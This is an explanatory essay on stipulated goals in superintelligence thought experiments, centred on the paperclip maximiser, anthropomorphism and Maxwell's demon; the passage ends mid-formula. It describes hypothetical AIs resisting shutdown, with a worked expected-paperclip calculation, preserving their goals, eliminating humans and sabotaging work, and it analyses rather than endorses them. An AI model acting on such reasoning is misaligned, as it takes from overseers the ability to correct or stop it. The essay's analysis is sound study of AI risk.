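# Stipulated goals in thought experiments about superintelligence

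## What does it mean to stipulate a superintelligence's goals?

A stipulated goal is a goal that a writer gives an imagined AI as a premise of an argument, without inferring it from evidence or predicting that any real machine will have it. Such premises are common in writing about superintelligence, and the best known is about paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he attributed the goal to a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, after which it starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

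Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) added two more examples of goals that make no reference to people. One AI's only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and the other AI's goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely.

The origin of the paperclip example is slightly uncertain. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a forum devoted largely to AI risk, credits the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list called Extropians. His earliest known message about it dates from March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but must have written it some time before, so it is unclear from the dates who had the idea first. According to the entry, paperclips were chosen because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because they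 carry little emotional weight compared with curing cancer or winning wars.

### Goals, utility functions and superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. On Bostrom's version of this definition the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it was good at one thing only. Nor does the scientific community, which is too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. The definition concerns performance and leaves open what the system wants. In the 2012 paper "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system can put that skill to work for one end or another. (The claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal is the orthogonality thesis.)

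An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls these "supergoals" and "subgoals", and gives the example of someone who opens a car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job that brings in money. An instrumental goal gets all its value from what it leads to. In Yudkowsky's worked example, doing A scores 23.75 and not doing A scores 8.94, a margin of 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A then inherits a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If a later outcome loses value and A's margin shrinks to 10.06, E's value drops to 8.35, although nothing about E has changed.

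A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a theorist can model an agent as choosing the action with the highest expected number. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines the paperclip case in these terms. Utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If an outcome contains n paperclips, and t₁, t₂ and so on are their lifetimes in seconds, then up to a constant

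U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest total. Suppose one plan is certain to yield 5,000 paperclips, and another has a 1% chance of yielding a million that last just as long and a 99% chance of yielding none. The agent chooses the second plan, because its expected yield is 10,000. Humans do not appear in the formula, so they can affect the agent's choice only by changing how many paperclips there are or how long the paperclips last. Arbital does not require that the agent calculate perfectly, only that when it has evaluated two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

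Few people could be described as having a single final goal. Bostrom noted that human motivation is a mixture of competing drives, plans and ideals that shift with a person's state, and that humans might not have a top goal at all. He therefore argued only that a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal would keep that goal. The paperclip stipulation makes one assumption about architecture (the machine has a single final goal) and another about content (that goal is to make paperclips), and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

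### Naturalistic goal systems

A goal system is a set of goals together with the machinery that pursues them. The simplest example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a thermostat that steers a house towards 73 degrees by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heating at 72. Yudkowsky counts this as goal-oriented behaviour. Goal-oriented cognition also requires representations of the actual and desired states of the world, and a procedure for choosing actions that are predicted to lead from the actual state to the desired one. Such a system's actions depend on its beliefs as much as on its goal, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

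A *naturalistic goal system* (not an established term) here means a goal and the machinery that pursues it, described entirely in terms of physical states and causes, without appeal to human emotion, moral insight or an inner self. The thermostat fits this definition. A paperclip maximiser would too, if an engineer could in principle describe it as a stored criterion for what counts as a paperclip, a model that predicts the results of actions, and a mechanism that triggers the highest-scoring action. "It wants paperclips" is then shorthand for that description. The shorthand is useful because the full causal account of any complicated system is very long, but it can also mislead. When predictions based on purpose go wrong, Yudkowsky advises going back "from teleology to causality", that is, from talk of purposes to talk of causes.

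The phrase could also refer to goals of the kind that natural selection produces, such as survival and reproduction. Bostrom illustrates these goals with an imagined alien. If it had evolved, it might well care about food, air, temperature, injury, predators and its offspring, and if it belonged to a social species, it might also resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. The paperclip goal is therefore naturalistic only in the physical sense, which is how the phrase is used from here on unless otherwise noted.

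### Four acts that are easy to confuse

"The AI wants paperclips" can be a stipulation in an argument, a report of what engineers have built, an interpretation of something a system did, or a prediction. The speaker takes on a different burden of justification in each case.

Someone who stipulates a goal makes no claim about any existing machine, so no observation of a machine can show the stipulation to be false. The stipulation can still be incoherent or useless for the question at hand.

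Stipulating a goal is different from programming or training it into a machine, which is engineering and can fail. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. In the same paper, he also makes an engineering claim, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That claim may be right, but it needs its own support, and an author who only stipulates a sand-counting AI doesn't need to make it.

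Popular retellings tend not to distinguish stipulating a superintelligence's goal from building a system that has it. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on LessWrong, describes the usual version, in which a man named John creates a superintelligent AI named Mary and makes a request of her. The post argues that this version gives readers a misconception about AI safety, because the difficulty is that nobody really knows how to give such systems the intended values, however precise the wording. The story also assumes that paperclips become the machine's final goal, when it might carry out the request for the sake of something else entirely.

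Yudkowsky has made a related complaint. According to LessWrong, many readers thought the example was about a machine told to make paperclips, but he has since said that he meant a machine whose makers aimed at some other goal and whose internal processes converged on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Bostrom's 2003 text, in which programmers botch the design, is closer to the readers' version. The difference matters a good deal for judging how likely such a machine is, but not for the stipulation itself, because the machine has the same utility function either way.

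Attributing a goal to an observed system requires evidence from its behaviour. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* illustrates this with an imaginary adding machine. If the machine is given 62 and adds 5, this proves little, since it may add 5 to everything. If it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, an observer can reasonably suppose that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. But if it then adds 8 to 61, the observer has to consider that it may never have represented 67 and may only have a separate reflex for each number it was given before. People have made much wilder attributions on less evidence, including the text's examples of goals ascribed to the Sun, the winds and rocks. Such errors are possible only because the attributions are about real systems.

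Predicting the goal of a future system is harder still, because there is no behaviour to observe yet. Bostrom lists three sources of information, none of which gives a reason to expect paperclips in particular. If the designers are competent, the system will pursue the goal they set. If they copy a human brain in software, the copy may inherit the original's motives. Even if we know almost nothing about the final goal, we may be able to infer some instrumental goals, because they would be useful for nearly any final goal (a claim known as instrumental convergence).

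### The form of the arguments

Most arguments from stipulated goals have four parts: a goal, a level of ability, a situation, and a conclusion about how the agent would treat humans, which the author derives from the other three. In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) states all four in three sentences, while other versions leave more for the reader to fill in. His agent wants to maximise the number of paperclips and is powerful enough to get what it wants. Humans could switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms that could be made into paperclips, so it might want to eliminate them.

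| Goal | Ability | Situation | Derived treatment of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible (Bostrom, 2014) | Superintelligent and able to get its way | Humans might switch it off, and their atoms are usable | It might eliminate them and use the atoms |
| Decimals of pi (Bostrom, 2012) | Superintelligent | It expects more decimals if it destroys humanity than if it cooperates | It stops cooperating and turns on them |
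| A solution to the Riemann hypothesis (LessWrong) | Implicit: it can rebuild matter on a vast scale | More processors would help | It might turn all available mass into processors |
| As many smiles as possible (LessWrong) | Implicit: it can reshape bodies | A smile counts whether or not anyone is happy | It could rearrange human faces into smiles |

The pi example shows how much the machine's behavior depends on its situation. Bostrom allows that someone might arrange matters so that the best way for the machine to get its decimals is to promote human welfare. With the same goal and ability, the machine helps people in one situation and destroys them in another, depending on which course it expects to yield more decimals.

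The derivation is also a separate part, and a reader can accept everything before it and still reject the conclusion. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, does roughly this in *Let's make paperclips!*. Arun starts from the usual story of an AI with one objective but suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich".

Harm to humans can be part of a thought experiment's premise or a result of it. The film *Terminator* assumes a hostile machine. In the paperclip case, the stipulated goal doesn't mention humans, and any harm to them results from the machine's pursuit of that goal. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) concluded that nearly all the scientifically and philosophically informed accounts of the danger concern indifference and dismiss malevolence, and that critics often attack the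 plots of films instead. Such criticism doesn't apply to the paperclip argument, though the argument may have other faults.

### Possibility, conditional, forecast

An author who has worked through the four parts can use the result to show that something is possible, to support a conditional claim, or to make a forecast.

A stipulated goal needs the least justification when it is used only to show that something is possible. Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in 2003 to show that artificial intellects need not have human-like motives. One coherent example is enough to show this, however improbable it is. Anyone who holds that a superintelligence would have to be benevolent must find something incoherent in the example.

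A conditional has the form "if it wanted this, it would do that". The conclusion has to follow from the stated goal, ability and situation, but the author need not believe that the three will ever occur together. For example, suppose an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, without converting the Earth into processors. This would disprove a forecast that any AI put to work on the problem would seize the planet, but not the conditional, which concerns a machine that cares only about the solution and has the power to rebuild its surroundings.

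A forecast needs probabilities. Write G for the stipulated goal, A for the ability, S for the situation and H for harm to humans. Then

P(H) ≥ P(G, A and S) × P(H given G, A and S)

The thought experiment helps estimate only the last factor, the probability of harm given the stipulated case. Suppose a reader concludes from it that this probability is 90%, but puts the chance of the case itself at one in a million. The argument then supports a risk of only 0.9 in a million, and anyone who thinks the total risk is higher needs another argument for the difference.

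Defenders usually look for it by widening the goal. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom goes directly from paperclips to saying that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications. Arbital makes the same move explicitly, explaining that people who predict a badly designed AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" mean that it will pursue some goal, not necessarily paperclips, that is not very near to what humans prefer and has results just as worthless by human standards. If that is right, P(G, A and S) is no longer tiny, because G now covers a vast range of goals. But developers do not pick goals at random, so what is true of most *possible* goals may not be true of most goals they are likely to produce. How far their efforts narrow the range is an engineering question, and the stipulation provides no evidence on it.

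Most of the dispute over stipulated goals is about this step from a conditional claim to a forecast. People who object that no company would ever build a paperclip maximiser are disputing a literal forecast, but paperclips were chosen partly because nobody was likely to build such a machine. The usual reply, that the goal was only a premise, is correct, but it also means that the premise alone gives no reason to expect the harm.

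## How does stipulating a goal differ from anthropomorphising the AI?

Some people reject the paperclip argument before it reaches a forecast because they think its author has projected human traits onto a computer. A machine that wants something, protects itself and gets rid of whoever is in its way sounds to them like a ruthless person.

Anthropomorphism here means assuming without further argument that a non-human system has human-like motives, feelings or ways of thinking. Attributing a human-like trait to a system is not a mistake when there is good evidence for it. Stipulating a goal seems quite different, because the author openly assumes something for the sake of argument, and in the paperclip case the assumed motive is not even a human one. But the same author can easily do both. A writer may stipulate a goal that makes no reference to people and then, when working out the consequences,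 describe the machine as sulking, gloating or panicking. A reader therefore has to check the later steps of the argument for anthropomorphism, even when the goal was openly stipulated.

### Why a machine would lack human motives by default

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, illustrates anthropomorphism with pulp science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman. An alien that evolved separately from humans has no obvious reason to desire women, and the artist probably never considered how it would see one. The artist found the woman attractive, treated this as a fact about her alone, and so saw no need to explain the alien's desire. Someone who treats unpaid work as infuriating in itself, or death as frightening in itself, can likewise assume that a machine would feel the same way.

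Bostrom, who quotes the passage, explains why people so easily underestimate the differences between minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different because we judge them by the people we know, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and the two would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom also distinguishes projecting an ability (the vending machine is taking a long time to think about my hot chocolate) from projecting a motive (my car didn't want to start). Arguments from stipulated goals assume the machine's abilities, so the charge of anthropomorphism against them mostly concerns motives.

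*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* makes the fullest case against projecting motives. In it, Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do if someone punched it in the nose. A human would usually punch back, with adrenaline and fists ready before any conscious thought. A very inexperienced AI might notice only that a fist had hit its nose, and decide to stand somewhere else next time. An AI that knew a little about people would infer that the attacker meant to do it, and might ask whether the punch served some useful purpose. It could then try to block the next fist, change the attacker's decision, or remove the motive behind it. It would have no obvious reason to hit back, because hurting a human does not in itself serve the AI's goals.

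To arrive at retaliation by reasoning, the AI would have to work out that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans evolved the instinct to retaliate for the same reason, but a person can hit back without thinking about that reason, whereas the AI would have no other reason to do so. Yudkowsky writes that retaliation is "just another subgoal" for such an AI. It would drop the subgoal as soon as hitting back stopped being useful.

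He also considers the objection that an AI would give itself the instinct to retaliate for the sake of speed. Human neurons perform only about 200 steps a second, so people need reactions that are ready in advance. A processor that performs two billion steps a second can go through the reasons for retaliating each time with almost no delay. An instinct would make the response perhaps 1% faster at best, and it would sometimes trigger when retaliation damaged the AI's other goals, so on balance it would set those goals back.

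Yudkowsky extends the argument to selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have goals that centre on themselves, but nothing comparable makes an AI's goals centre on itself. He suggests that if someone pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it might turn round to see what was behind it. Unlike a selfless person, who overrides their own interests, this AI has none to override, and a designer would have to add selfishness. The paperclip maximiser also lacks self-centred goals, since its utility function gives its own existence weight only as a means to paperclips.

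Projection can also make an AI look safer than it is, as when people hope that AIs will treat them well if they treat AIs well. Yudkowsky grants that any intelligent agent living among rough equals has reason to keep useful allies, even an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or one that wants to exterminate humanity. But human friends often stay loyal after the friendship has stopped being useful, and he sees no reason to expect this of an AI unless someone builds it in.

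These arguments remove the default expectation that an AI will retaliate or be selfish, but they don't show that no AI ever will. They rely on the premise that complicated instincts do not appear in source code by themselves. That is very plausible for a program that people write by hand, but less clearly relevant to a system that learns from an enormous record of human behaviour.

### The opposite mistake

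In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares describe a second error. Mechanomorphism, as they call it, means assuming without further argument that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, blind and rigid. (The word has another use. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, apply it to seeing machine-like properties in things that are not machines, such as people.)

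Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but they reject two arguments for that conclusion. The first is that AIs will take revenge on us for making them work hard without pay. This is anthropomorphic, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that produces vengefulness or a sense of fairness in humans. The second is that AIs will carry on with a task until it kills everyone, never knowing that people wanted something else. This is mechanomorphic, because an AI that is good enough at predicting the world will know what its operators meant. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead that the AI won't care what its operators meant.

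Popular retellings of the paperclip story often make the mechanomorphic error of having the machine take a request too literally, as if it were too stupid to see the point. The stipulated superintelligence may understand exactly what its makers hoped for, but this knowledge changes its behaviour only if it affects how many paperclips there will be.

The two errors can also occur together. In the film *The Matrix*, the machines are cold and logical and therefore feel disgust at human emotion, even though disgust is itself an emotion.

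Yudkowsky and Soares give a real example from chess. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, said that a machine would never beat him, because he thought that intelligence included intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him for no immediate gain, and Kasparov called it a "wonderful and extremely human move". He lost a match to Deep Blue the following year. Deep Blue had no intuition about pawns or love of chess. It searched through enormous numbers of positions, and some of the winning moves it found were ones that humans consider inspired. Kasparov had pictured a human player without the insight, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as anthropomorphism with an extra step. Treating Deep Blue as though it wanted to win helped to predict its moves, but it would have been wrong to expect pride or nerves from it as well.

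### Asking what licenses each step

The Deep Blue example suggests testing arguments about imagined machines by asking what justifies each step from a goal to a behaviour. One possible justification is means-end reasoning, which shows that the behaviour would achieve more of the goal than the alternatives would, given the machine's abilities and situation. Another is that a person in the machine's position would react that way. A step justified like this is anthropomorphic unless the author gives some reason to think that the machine contains whatever produces the reaction in people.

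To tell whether a predicted behaviour follows from the stipulated goal or from anthropomorphising the AI, it helps to change the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves the goal. Behaviour that follows from the goal should then disappear, whereas a human reaction would often persist.

The sentence "The AI resents unpaid work" mentions no goal from which the resentment could be derived. It seems natural only because most people would be resentful. An AI with some goal might still demand wages if money would help it, or punish people who refused to pay if this would make others more generous, but it would give up these strategies if they stopped working. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* makes the same point about rebellion. A badly designed AI might do things that humans would call hostile, but "rebellion" suggests a hidden, burning resentment, which Yudkowsky traces to ancestors who competed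 for status within tribes.

*The paperclip AI avoids shutdown because shutdown means fewer paperclips.* Here the author has stated the licence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the comparison formally. Let V(continue) be the expected value, by the agent's own criterion, of a plan that keeps it running, and V(stop) that of a plan that accepts interruption. The criterion favours staying on when

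V(continue) > V(stop)

with the costs of each plan included. Suppose that the machine expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps running, that preventing the shutdown would use up resources worth 50,000 of them, and that a shutdown today would leave only 20,000. Staying on is worth 950,000 paperclips and stopping is worth 20,000, so it stays on. Now suppose instead that its owners will replace it with a better machine that will make 1.2 million. It should let them switch it off. A person who is afraid of dying would find little comfort in a more productive replacement, and this difference shows that the original step did not depend on fear. Bostrom notes similarly that software which can copy itself or change bodies may have little use for preserving any particular piece of hardware.

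Passing the test shows only that the reasoning does not anthropomorphise the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that finding an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a real system will recognise it, act on it or have the means to succeed.

Word choice can make an AI's self-preservation sound like fear. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called tendencies such as self-preservation "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom objects in a footnote that "drive" suggests a psychological tug that willpower may sometimes resist. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill out a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, the paperclip AI has a reason to preserve itself because surviving helps it make paperclips, and it needs no urge to survive.

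Nothing in the goal of making paperclips leads an AI to despise humans. The AI may have reasons to remove people who obstruct it, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that resisting human intervention does not imply hating the people who intervene. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) gives an example of harm without ill will. A household robot serves the family pet for dinner because it correctly infers that the pet is nutritious and does not know that the family loves it.

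Saying that a paperclip maximiser "despises" humans changes how we would expect it to behave, even if the humans die either way. A contemptuous machine would humiliate people when it had nothing to gain, or explain to them at length why they deserved to be replaced. A paperclip maximiser would do these things only if they led to more paperclips. It would also spare, or even help, people whose work increased its output, whereas a contemptuous machine might destroy them anyway.

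*The paperclip AI reflects on its goal and keeps it.* This is a hard case, because "reflects" can mean two things.

On a means-end reading, the agent uses its current goal to evaluate a change of goal, as it would any other action. If it came to want staples, it would make fewer paperclips, so it declines to change. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI uses the same reasoning to turn down an instinct for retaliation. Bostrom also lists exceptions, in which an agent has means-end reasons to change its goal. It might do so to win the trust of potential partners, to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals, because one of its goals concerns what its goals should be, or because storing part of a complicated utility function takes more resources than it is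 worth.

When people reflect on a goal, they usually draw on more than the goal itself. A man who has collected matchboxes for thirty years may ask himself whether it was worth it, and consider his other interests, his boredom and what his children think. He may give up the hobby as pointless or cling to it because it has become part of who he is. Readers who expect a superintelligence to see through its silly goal are imagining something like the first outcome, and readers who picture it as stubbornly attached to paperclips are imagining the second, but neither follows from stipulating the goal.

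The sentence therefore passes only with two premises about how the machine works. The machine must have no other final goal by which it could judge paperclips pointless, and any process that approves changes to its goal must use that same goal as the standard. The usual stipulation includes the first premise but often leaves the second unstated. A machine could have paperclips as its only final goal today and still be designed in a way that lets the goal drift or revises it by some other rule. Critics dispute whether a superintelligence could have the required structure at all, and one of them, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, calls the charge of anthropomorphism a red herring.

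### Is the maximiser itself modelled on a person?

So far the test has taken the goal for granted. A deeper objection is that the single-minded maximiser is itself modelled on humans. In the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler observes that studies of superintelligence have typically imagined AI as the mind of a rational agent that pursues utility. This abstraction began as an idealised model of human decision makers. It is close to the rational agent of economics textbooks, except that it maximises paperclips instead of consumption. Drexler contrasts it with the systems developers were building, which were quite unlike minds and provided services by performing tasks.

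Drexler is right that the model was first made to describe humans, but that does not make the maximiser human-like. Real people have competing motives, so they fit the model poorly. Theorists can apply such a model to something else, as biologists have done with game theory. The shutdown comparison does not rely on human traits such as pride or fear of death. If it did, one could reasonably suspect that the paperclip maximiser was a human planner with sympathy and boredom removed, the kind of subtraction that misled Kasparov about Deep Blue.

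Drexler's point has more force against the assumption that a superintelligence would be a unified agent. *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, describes a similar assumption, the "creature frame", in which we expect an intelligent system to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints because every intelligence we have met arose through evolution. Asking what a stipulated agent would do does not involve this mistake, but someone who treats that agent as the normal form of advanced AI may well be making it, and needs an argument based on how such systems are made and used.

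The writer Venkatesh Rao goes further in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, criticising what the essay calls "hyperanthropomorphic projection". This means attributing to AI "super" versions of traits we see in ourselves, such as intelligence, intentionality and self-awareness, without any good theory of what these traits are. Rao accepts that a thermostat set to 68°F has an intention in a modest and harmless sense, but objects when people use the same word for paperclip maximisers and godlike AIs with inscrutable goals, as though the simple sense obviously carried over. Rao also denies that people can justify this by extrapolating some measurable quantity. If thinking more moves ahead made something superintelligent, a printed bus schedule would arguably qualify, since it "thinks" a thousand moves ahead.

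Rao concludes that talk of superintelligence makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for conscious experience. Rao allows that a computer could meet this condition and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, may have had some very limited experience of a world. But Rao denies that GPT-3, a language model that learned from internet text, had any such experience, arguing that this text is a junk-heap of fragments and is not about a world in the way an infant's visual field is.

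A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* replied that consciousness has very little to do with the fears usually described on that forum. This seems right for the paperclip argument. The comparison between continuing and stopping depends on the expected number of paperclips, not on whether the AI experiences anything, and Deep Blue could beat Kasparov whether or not it was conscious. Rao could answer that a system needs a coherent experience of the world before it can become generally capable. But this concerns the machine's ability, which the thought experiment also assumes, and does not show that the goal is a projection.

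Rao thought that a model trained on internet data could get at most a dreamlike experience with no space or distance in it. Some evidence counts against the view that text alone cannot give a system any orderly picture of a world, though it does not show that the system has experience. Freire and colleagues describe a GPT-like model that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello but developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's play changed. Other researchers found representations of space and time inside the language model Llama 2. Freire and colleagues caution that a model does not always use the information that researchers can read from its internals.

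Part of Rao's objection is still fair. A thermostat's goal is easy to describe in physical terms, but nobody has written such a description for a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Someone who stipulates a goal can assume that such a description exists, but a forecaster has to give reasons to think that "goal" will still usefully describe the system.

### Wanting without feeling

One might also object that any talk of goals, however modest, borrows from human psychology, in large part through its verbs. Freire and colleagues note that the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already implies that the program is an intentional speaker. Pictures can have the same effect. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move about and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Since people see motives even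 in moving shapes, an AI's seeming to want something is very weak evidence that it does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour well. In his example of a chess program, saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen is usually more practical than tracing its calculations. Freire and colleagues emphasise that someone who adopts the stance makes no claim about the program's real nature.

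*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "want" in much the same way. It proposes that the law should hold AI agents responsible through a new kind of corporation, which would give the agents something to lose. The paper defines an agent as something that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. "Want" is shorthand for this pattern, and predictions based on it do not depend on what failure feels like to the agent, if it feels like anything. This is the paper's response to the objection that penalties work on people because they frustrate desires and cause fear or pain, and that an AI has none of these.

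This is enough to defend the claim about shutdown, which is only that the machine will act so as to end up with more paperclips, but it leaves several questions open.

Dennett's intentional stance works when a system's behaviour is rationally directed by its information and goals. Anyone can check this for a chess program by playing it, but an imagined superintelligence has no record to check, so the author has to assume as a premise that it is rational. That is legitimate, but the stance's success with chess programs doesn't show that it will succeed with whatever developers build next.

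If a "want" is defined by behaviour, it is also only as precise as that behaviour. As with the imaginary adding machine, several descriptions of what a system wants may fit everything it has done so far but imply different behaviour in new situations, which a superintelligence would constantly face. A stipulation avoids this problem only because the author chooses the goal.

The purely behavioural sense also does not cover reflection. A machine that reflects on its goal and keeps it goes through an internal process in which it considers a change and uses its present goal to evaluate it. Arbel and colleagues consider it a virtue of their approach that it involves no peeking inside the black box. That is enough for a legal incentive, but a claim about reflection requires someone to look inside or stipulate what is there. A physical description of the goal system therefore suits this case better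 than a behavioural one.

Neither answer shows that a system has no feelings. If it had them, they might matter morally and might affect what it does.

### When an AI resembles people for a reason

Engineers can deliberately build human-like traits into a machine, as well as read them into it by mistake. Sarma and Hay use the term anthropomorphic *bias* for assuming by default that an arbitrary AI will have things in common with people, and add that in practice this bias almost always comes with an assumption of malevolence. Anthropomorphic *design* means deliberately building a particular AI that shares important features with the human mind. They suspect that this may even be necessary to make AI compatible with human values. They propose starting with motives that humans share with other mammals, such as attachment, playfulness and anger, and letting the AI refine its model of human values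 by observing people.

If someone built such a system, it might be reasonable to predict that it would get angry, because the prediction would rest on its design, as a prediction about a paperclip maximiser rests on its goal. But human-like design can also be superficial. Freire and colleagues use the term for outward cues such as names, voices, emotional language and first-person speech. A customer service bot that apologises warmly has human-like design in this sense, but its apology is no reason to expect it to behave like someone who feels sorry.

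Language models are a more difficult case because their resemblance to people is partly a by-product of learning to predict text that humans wrote. That text is full of people who resent unfair treatment, fear death and take revenge. Yudkowsky anticipated something of the kind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He wrote that an AI was unlikely to reinvent retaliation, partly because it would already have come across thousands or millions of hints on the internet that humans punch back. He added in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the response from human literature, but might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. He treated this as a side issue, but it matters much more for language models, since a reaction doesn't have to evolve or be written into source code if a model can learn it from examples.

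Freire and colleagues argue that human-like dialogue is not sufficient evidence of human-like experience. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They also report that when a model gives a sensible answer to a moral question, it is hard to know whether it reasoned about the problem or reproduced a pattern from its training data. Other researchers call this difficulty the facsimile problem.

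This caution is compatible with expecting human-like behaviour. Some researchers describe what a model says as role-play, in which case it could produce the words of a resentful employee without feeling resentment. If the model can also send emails and delete files, it might act like a resentful employee too, and its lack of resentment would make little difference to the people affected. The claim "The AI resents unpaid work" fails the licence test when it rests on what a person would feel. But a prediction that a particular model will sabotage its work when told that it is unpaid, because it learned from human text, has a causal basis, and an experiment could show it to be false. Evidence of this sort is needed to determine how human-like current models are in such respects.

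Defenders of the paperclip argument stipulate that a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, which excludes by definition any leftover human habits, whether spite or compassion. They are entitled to do so in a thought experiment. But if they apply the conclusion to an AI that learned from human text, they have to explain why those habits would be absent or too weak to matter. Assuming this without argument, on the grounds that the AI is only a machine, would be mechanomorphism.

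## When may a thought experiment assume its central premise?

Physicists regularly assume stranger things than a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that could follow every molecule in a gas. The being operates a small door between two chambers, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools without anyone doing work, which contradicts the second law of thermodynamics.

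Maxwell's demon doesn't have to exist for the argument to work, so nobody asks for evidence that it does. *The Worst Thought Experiment*, by the philosopher of science John Norton, explains that Maxwell's point was that people lack the demon's powers. We can only handle molecules in bulk, and the second law depends on this limitation. Some early readers objected anyway. In 1879 *The Popular Science Monthly* ran an unsigned editorial, "Explanations that do not explain", about a lecture on the demon by Lord Kelvin. According to the Skulls in the Stars blog post *Maxwell invents a demon, people get angry (1879)* (2025), the editorial's writer had missed the point and seemed angry that Maxwell had introduced the demon at all.

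*Thought Experiments* (Stuart 2020) describes an account on which a thought experiment resembles a children's game of cops and robbers. Once the players agree that a stick is a gun, it would be silly to object that it is only a stick, but a player can still break the rules, for instance by refusing to go to jail when caught. Similarly, someone who stipulates an AI whose goal is to make paperclips decides what is true at the start, and then has to work out what follows.

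The demon's later history shows that an assumption can be acceptable in one argument but not in another. In 1905 Einstein explained that tiny particles in water jiggle because molecules collide with them. Whenever such a particle rises, heat has turned completely into work, which is a very small violation of the second law. Physicists now wanted to know whether a device could add these violations up, so it mattered how the demon worked. Marian Smoluchowski considered replacing the demon with a trapdoor on a weak spring that opened in only one direction. For a single molecule to push it open, the trapdoor would have to be so light that its own thermal motion would make it flap and let molecules through both ways. Maxwell could assume a perfect doorkeeper because he was only illustrating why the law holds, but someone who claimed that a real device could break the law could not assume one.

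### Thought experiments as arguments

Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are arguments told as vivid stories, and that they succeed or fail as arguments do. In his view, thinking alone can only transform what we already know, so whatever a thought experiment teaches us about the world must come from its premises. We should therefore believe the result only as far as the argument supports it. If the result is wrong, either a premise is false or a step does not follow.

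The Roman poet Lucretius, for example, argued that space must be infinite. If it had an edge, someone could throw a spear at it. Either the spear would fly through, or something beyond the edge would stop it, and either way there would be space beyond the edge. This argument shows only that space has no edge. His conclusion also requires the false premise that a finite space must have an edge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), a circle is a counterexample, since someone moving round it never reaches an end although its length is finite.

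Norton is especially interested in pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. Suppose a helicopter rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v, producing a lift of

L = mv

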